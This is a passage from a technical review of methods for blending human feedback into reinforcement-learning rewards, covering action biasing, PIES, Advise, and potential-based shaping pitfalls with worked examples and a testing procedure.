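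Some of the human reward models from these sessions would have made a TAMER agent loop forever from certain starting positions. Agents that combined such a model with the task reward did about as well as those with sounder models. With action biasing, both groups averaged between −98 and −104 per episode. When the human reward was added to the task reward, the averages ranged from −131 to −162.

The 2012 paper refined the method for setting the weight. The program describes each situation by a list of features, each between 0 and 1, that measure how close it is to various reference points. Every feature fᵢ has a trace eᵢ, also between 0 and 1, that records how recently the trainer was active nearby. During training, the program adds 0.2fᵢ to each trace, up to a maximum of 1. At other times, it multiplies every trace by a number slightly below 1. The weight is then

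w = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose there are two features and the trainer has been active only near the first, so the traces are 1 and 0. In a situation with features 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 0.9c. In one with features 0.05 and 0.95, it is 0.05c. The trainer's feedback therefore has a strong effect where it is recent and little effect elsewhere, and its influence fades everywhere once training stops.

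Knox and Stone tested action biasing and control sharing, starting the human training at the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes. All the combinations did better than Sarsa alone, and even the weakest collected almost twice as much reward in cart pole. But each combination had only three runs per task, and the trainer was one of the researchers. Knox and Stone acknowledge that three runs are too few for statistical significance, so they overstate the result when they call it conclusive that human training still helps after an agent has learned alone for a while.

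They also doubted that anyone could prove such a method correct "without brittle assumptions about the human". The human reward's influence fades only if the trainer stops giving it, so a trainer who keeps giving bad advice can keep its weight high forever.

### Explicit shaping

The 2015 method for converting advice into a potential failed to preserve the optimal policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* proposes an alternative called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). Like action biasing, PIES leaves the task reward unchanged, but it adds up advice over future steps.

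The agent keeps two tables. Sarsa updates Q from the task reward. The second table, Φ, learns from the negated advice by the same update as in the 2015 method, so −Φ estimates the discounted advice the agent can expect to receive. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 5, the advice has no influence from the sixth episode onwards.

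The advice therefore affects the choice of action, as Bahrpeyma also describes it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* instead describes PIES as shrinking the shaping rewards. These descriptions are closer than they seem, because a policy's returns from the task reward and the advice add up. PIES with accurate tables therefore ranks actions as if the designer had added the advice to the reward at weight ξ.

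PIES can therefore cause loops that action biasing avoids. With advice of 3 for moving from A to B, the agent prefers circling while ξ is above about 0.70. If episodes have a time limit, this phase ends by the third episode with C = 5 and by the sixteenth with C = 50. The separate table helps when ξ reaches zero, because all the advice then drops out at once and Q contains no praise to unlearn. Sarsa still needs time to update values that describe the old, biased behaviour.

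Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES in the same 2 × 2 grid as the 2015 method. Agents still learned the shortest route when the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. With good advice, they learned slightly faster than Sarsa alone, which already needed very few episodes. The improvement was clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and in cart pole, where PIES beat both Sarsa alone and the corrected 2015 method. The researchers tested only good advice in these two tasks.

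The researchers chose C by trying several values. The best was 5 for bad advice in the small grid and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism. Because a fixed schedule wastes experience on bad advice and may drop good advice too early, the paper proposes a version that uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the most reward.

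Behboudian and colleagues consider it an advantage to sum advice over future steps, because the agent then accounts for the advice's long-term consequences. The Mountain Car results suggest the opposite, at least for human feedback, because summing it over future steps caused the collapse. The PIES experiments don't settle the question, because a program gave all the advice.

The 2025 paper tested a version that does shrink a reward in Montezuma's Revenge. This version, which the paper calls its own extension of PIES, multiplies an exploration bonus by a weight that falls to zero halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. By then the remaining reward had the right optimal policy, but the agents could no longer learn well without the bonus. Their average score was lower than with a constant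 bonus, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Action biasing still requires someone to decide how many points of task reward a "yes, that's right" is worth. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid this by treating feedback as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number, C, the probability that a label of "right" or "wrong" is correct. (This C has nothing to do with the one in PIES.)

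For each action in a state, the program counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones to get Δ. If exactly one action is best and the trainer's errors are independent, the probability that it is action a is proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Suppose C = 0.8, and at B the trainer has labeled going to G "right" two more times than "wrong", and has labeled going back "wrong" once. The formula gives 0.8² / 0.2 = 3.2 for going to G and 0.2² / 0.8 = 0.05 for going back. After scaling these to add up to 1, the probability of going to G based on the feedback is about 98.5%.

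The agent also uses Bayesian Q-learning to estimate from the task reward how likely each action is to be best. This method stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results. If the agent's experience suggests only a 30% chance that going to G is best, the combined probability is about 96.5%. At C = 0.5, the feedback carries no information and the agent relies on its own experience.

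Advise has no fading weight. If the trainer stops, the amount of feedback stays fixed while the evidence from the task grows, so continued exploration can eventually correct a mistake. If the trainer continues, the result depends on whether the trainer's errors are independent, as Advise assumes. Ten "right" labels for going back from B, with none for going to G, would produce odds of about a million to one (4¹⁰) in favour of the wrong action. Those odds are reasonable if each label is a separate observation, but not if the trainer misunderstands the task.

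Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with 500 runs of 300 episodes each. They used a simulated teacher, which let them vary how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. The table shows the gain in total reward over Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a fraction of the highest possible total.

| Method | Pac-Man, constant and correct feedback | Frogger, constant and correct feedback | Pac-Man, feedback half the time, 80% correct | Frogger, feedback half the time, 80% correct |
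|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Two further conditions tested rare and unreliable feedback. In one, feedback was always correct but came only 10% of the time. In the other, it always came but was correct only 55% of the time. Advise scored no more than 0.01 below the baseline in both, while control sharing fell to −2.87 in one. The paper's column heading links that figure to rare feedback, but its text links it to unreliable feedback. The text is more plausible, since a few correct labels shouldn't do so much damage.

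Adding feedback to the reward again caused loops. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for each label at 1 to prevent loops. In Pac-Man, the agent sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost approached.

In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 labelled states, the other three methods had almost no effect because their influence faded before the agent had learned much. Advise still helped with its settings unchanged. However, the comparison favoured Advise, because it received the true value of C while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When the researchers set Advise's estimate of C to 0.55 instead of the true 0.8, it did little better than the baseline. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

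The method also assumes that each state has only one best action. The researchers made this true by subtracting 10 from the task reward for every additional optimal action, so the experiments used slightly altered tasks. They left the problem of matching delayed feedback to the right action for later work. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds on Advise and uses the same formula to combine labels from many people.

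## Where the guarantee fails in real training

A designer who has a potential Φ doesn't need to fade out the human reward. But the 1999 theorem covers a never-ending discounted task with a fixed potential. In real training, episodes end, the potential changes, the agent learns from old data, and training stops before the agent has found an optimal policy.

### The potential of the last state

After T steps, the extra rewards along a path add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and it depends on where the agent ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this leftover term can change the optimal policy.

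Suppose B in the three-state task has a second exit, E, with a task reward of 8, and someone gives E a potential of 3, while G has a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts wΦ(B) from the reward for either exit, so the agent compares 10 for G with 8 + 0.9 × 3w for E. It prefers E when 2.7w exceeds 2, which means w is above about 0.74. Its task return from A then falls from 9 to 7.2. Grześ gives a more extreme case, in which one exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent takes the second exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

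Setting the potential to 0 in every state where an episode ends fixes this. The last step then subtracts the full potential of the state before it. In the example, G is worth 10 − wΦ(B) and E is worth 8 − wΦ(B), so the gap is 2 at every weight.

Two simpler repairs don't work in general. Grześ suggested in 2010 that the last extra reward should be 0, but the total extra reward then still depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between exits. The other repair, giving every exit the same potential, is safe without discounting because every finished episode then gets the same extra amount. With discounting, the amount also depends on when the episode ends. For example, if G has a potential of −12 and w = 1, the step to G loses 10.8 on arrival and gains only 10, so the agent does better by never finishing.

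A learned potential is unlikely to be exactly 0 at the exits, so the program has to set it to 0 there. Without this step, the agents that Suay and colleagues trained may still have learned the right policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they did. A designer can spot the problem by recording which exit ends each episode. If the agent switches to a worse exit as w rises, the exits' potentials are the first thing to check.

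### Time limits

Most training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ requires that final state to have a potential of 0 too, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) kept the usual potential at the time limit. Either choice can be right, depending on what the limit means.

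*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) distinguishes two cases. In a timed game, the limit is part of the task. No reward can follow it, so the last state is an exit and its potential should be 0. The agent also has to know how much time is left. In the paper's example, an action gives a reward of 1, then a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy takes this action on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know the time left can do no better than never taking it.

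In the other case, the task itself has no limit, and the limit in training only gives the agent more varied experience. The program should fill in the missing rewards with the agent's value estimate for the state where it stopped, a method called bootstrapping. A simulated hopping robot trained this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

When a time limit ends an episode, the program should set the potential to 0 if and only if it sets the future value to 0. Suppose Φ(B) = 1 and w = 3, so that an agent trained on the combined reward values B at 7, and the program stops an episode just as the agent arrives at B from A. If the program keeps both the usual potential and the estimate of 7, the update target is 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, which is correct. If it sets the potential to 0 but keeps the estimate, the target is 6.3, and waiting at A looks better at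 8.1. If it keeps the potential but sets the future value to 0, the agent gets a reward of 2.7 for being at B when time runs out.

This mistake is hard to notice when episodes are long. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, so the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential, measured from the start of the episode. Measured from a step close to the limit, it would be nearly full size. Training with two different limits is a simple check, because a limit that isn't part of the task shouldn't affect the agent's final policy.

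### Changing potentials and stored moves

Many algorithms store the agent's moves in a replay buffer and learn from each move several times. If the potential changes in the meantime, as it usually does with live human feedback, the algorithm needs a rule for which version to use for an old move. Bahrpeyma distinguishes the choices that keep the added reward a difference of potentials from the one that does not.

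Suppose w = 1 and a trainer raises the potential of B from 1 to 4, with the other potentials at 0. The table shows the combined rewards a program could use for stored moves.

| Potentials used | A to B | B to A | B to G | Finishing from A | Circling from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both states | 0.9 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| New for both states | 3.6 | −4 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| New for the state entered, old for the state left | 3.6 | −1 | 9 | 11.7 | 14.21 |
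| Those in force at the time, with only the moves from B to A older than the change | 3.6 | −1 | 6 | 9 | 14.21 |

The third row shows the pairing that Bahrpeyma rules out. The agent gains potential at the new rate and loses it at the old one, so circling becomes the best policy.

The last row shows a subtler problem. The program stores every reward as the agent received it, which preserves the cancellation along the original path. But as Bahrpeyma points out, a sample from the buffer doesn't follow that path. If the agent went back from B early in training and later stopped doing so, every move from B to A in the buffer carries a small penalty and every move from B to G carries a large one. An agent that learns from this mixture will circle until newer moves replace the old ones.

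Recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids these loops, because the rewards then form an ordinary fixed-potential problem at each moment. However, the agent's value estimates still take time to adjust when the potential changes. In the example, the change lowers the correct estimates at B from 9 to 6 for going to G and from 7.1 to 4.1 for going back. If the program updates the estimate for G first, going back looks better, at 7.1 against 6, until its estimate also falls enough. With a table of values, the program could subtract 3 from both estimates at once, but a neural network has no such simple correction.

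A designer can also change the potential only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, which wastes data, or change the potential slowly, which keeps the errors small. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the problem with stored moves, but their value estimates also lag behind a changing potential.

Müller and Kudenko's program recalculates stored rewards, and they cite the theorem on changing potentials to justify this. Bahrpeyma replies that it's unclear from their description whether both potential terms change. If both do, the fixed-potential theorem applies between updates, but neither theorem covers the whole of training.

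A dip in task return after each update of the potential would be a sign of this problem. The designer can then freeze the potential and check whether the dips stop.

### Potentials from the agent's own values

When the potential is η times the agent's own value estimate, the reward depends on the estimates that it trains. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that this feedback settles down for a table of values if

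|η| + γ|1 + η| < 1,

which gives the range for η reported earlier. Under this condition, each full round of updates brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so all starting points lead to the same result. In the limit, the action values are

Q*(s, a) − [η / (1 + η)] V*(s).

As with a fixed potential, the subtracted term doesn't affect which action is best. With η = 0.05 in the three-state task, the values at B settle at about 9.52 for going to G and 7.62 for going back, and the gap is still 1.9. (The theorem as printed gives the final potential as V*/(1 + η). The proof gives ηV*/(1 + η), which fits the formula for the action values.)

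The Atari experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which puts the upper limit for η at about 0.005, but the smallest positive value they tested was 0.5. At η = 2, close to the best overall value, full updates in the three-state task diverge, as the estimate for B goes from 10 to −10 and then to about 93. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple learner of state values, the method amounts to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. A full update at η = 2 therefore acts like a learning rate of 3, which overshoots, while a learning rate of 0.1 acts like 0.3. Small learning rates may be why large values of η worked in practice.

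Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 of the 40 games and fell in 6. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. However, the game-by-game comparison favours the shaped agents, because the researchers compared the best of six values of η with a single unshaped setting, using five runs for each.

### Correct potentials that still mislead the agent

Even a fixed potential that is handled correctly where episodes end doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly or have a good policy when training stops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 runs. They registered the conditions and statistical tests in advance. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal, but could see only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area near it. In one task, a line of lava with one gap crossed the grid, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents learned with PPO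 (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the shortest walkable route. Both rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal. In the lava task, agents with the route potential learned faster than unshaped agents at both view sizes, while agents with the straight-line potential did not differ clearly from unshaped ones. None of the 20 agents that received a bonus for progress but no penalty for moving away learned the task.

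The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be 0. Stepping into lava from a state with potential −0.5 therefore earns +0.5, while the best step towards the goal from the same state earns only about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because an episode that ends in lava gets the same total extra reward as one that ends at the goal. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has learned only that stepping into lava gives a high reward.

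Adding 1 to every potential except those at the exits turns the reward for entering lava into a penalty. It also subtracts about 0.9 from the reward for stepping into the goal, where the task reward is at most 1. Smaller potentials would leave more of the goal's reward intact. If value estimates start at 0 and ordinary steps earn nothing, a good rule is to keep the potential of every non-exit state above 0 and well below the reward for success.

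In a version with a 5 × 5 view and a wall instead of lava, some agents with the route potential got stuck in loops and never learned, with or without the shift, so a loop doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* had already shown in 2025 that such constants can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. A Q-learning agent's first update raises its estimate for an action only if the combined reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. In a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, agents with starting estimates of 0 learned the route quickly, but those with starting estimates of 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

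In the three-state task, take Φ(B) = 1, w = 1 and starting estimates of 10. The first move from A to B has an update target of 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, so the right action immediately looks worse than waiting, which the agent hasn't tried. If the designer lowers the potentials of A and B by 10, every move between them earns 1 more. The target for the same move is then 10.9, while the estimate for waiting stays at 10. A fixed potential works like a change in starting values, so the shift cancels the high start.

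The researchers recommend a shift that adds

b = (1 − γ) × (starting value) − (usual task reward per step)

to each ordinary step. They tested it in the grid with a potential based on the true distance to the goal, a discount factor of 0.95 and five runs per setting. With a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the route within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting value.

With a task reward of −1 per step, the recommended shift made some runs succeed very quickly and others fail completely. For a starting value of 0, the shift lowers every potential except those at the exits by 20, which adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and 20 to the reward for the last one. The program also set the potential to 0 when it cut an episode off at 250 steps, so some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had happened to stop.

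The same paper reports ten runs per setting in two control tasks with a deep Q-learning agent. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, agents succeeded reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than unshaped agents, while those with a positive b scored close to zero. One likely reason is that a positive b immediately rewards dropping the pole. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step that ends the episode.

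On a more complex system, the choice between direct and potential-based rewards mattered more for tuning than for learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) describes a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run at a commanded speed. The researchers trained it with PPO ten times under each of three rewards: a baseline reward; the baseline plus direct rewards for posture, height and leg position; and the baseline plus the same three terms as potentials. They compared all the agents on the baseline reward alone.

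The agents with potentials learned only slightly faster and finished with slightly higher scores. Their results varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline. The researchers also added one term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its usual value. Potentials worked across most of this range, while large direct rewards made the robot prioritise posture over running. The form of the reward also affected the final gait. With a direct reward for a height of 0.60 metres, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres with the potential.

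These runs did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers left γ out of the shaping formula because including it made training unstable, but the agents still discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99. The formula without γ equals proper shaping plus 0.01Φ(next state), so the agents also received 1% of each next state's potential as a direct reward. This extra reward is small enough to explain why the potential's weight mattered so little, but it means the experiment is not a clean test of the guarantee.

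### A test procedure

The first test needs no training. The designer runs a few complete episodes, with random actions if necessary, and adds up the discounted extra rewards. For a fixed potential, the total must be −wΦ(s₀) in every episode. In the example with two exits, an episode that goes from A to E gives a total of 2.43w instead of 0. A missing discount factor or a mismatched pair of potentials can also change the total. If a training limit cuts the episode off, the correct total also includes wγᵀΦ(s_T).

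During training, the program should log the task return separately from the combined return, because a rise in the combined return may come entirely from the human reward. Bahrpeyma recommends measuring the task return throughout training and comparing it with that of a control group of agents trained without shaping but tuned with the same effort. If the potential changes during training, a third group should train with the potential frozen, to show whether the changes help. Each group needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance, since some of the failures above affected only some runs.

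The next step is to test the implementation with deliberately bad advice. The designer can reverse the potentials of A and B, or give the worse exit a high potential and check that the program replaces that potential with 0. A correct implementation may learn more slowly, but with enough training it should reach the same task return as the control. Good advice can't test this, because an agent that just follows the advice will also do well.

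Then the designer repeats the training at several weights, for example from a tenth of the intended weight to ten times it. With a correct potential, very high weights may slow learning but shouldn't change the final task return. A sudden drop in that return at one weight suggests that the extra reward has changed the optimal policy. In the example with two exits, the return from A drops from 9 to 7.2 just above w = 0.74. For a human reward that isn't a difference of potentials, the drop should come at the safe-weight limit, which the designer can calculate if they know the task well enough.

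For each run, the program should also record how often the agent revisits states, how long episodes last and how they end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that a bonus on every step can favour longer episodes. Negative potentials can favour shorter ones early in training, as the lava deaths show, so unusually short episodes are as important to check as long ones.

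If an agent circles, the designer can check whether the reward or the learning is at fault by steering the agent to the goal by hand and comparing the combined returns from circling and finishing. If circling earns more, as with plain praise at w = 3, the designer must change the reward. If finishing earns more, the agent has failed to learn, and the designer should look at exploration, starting values or the length of training.
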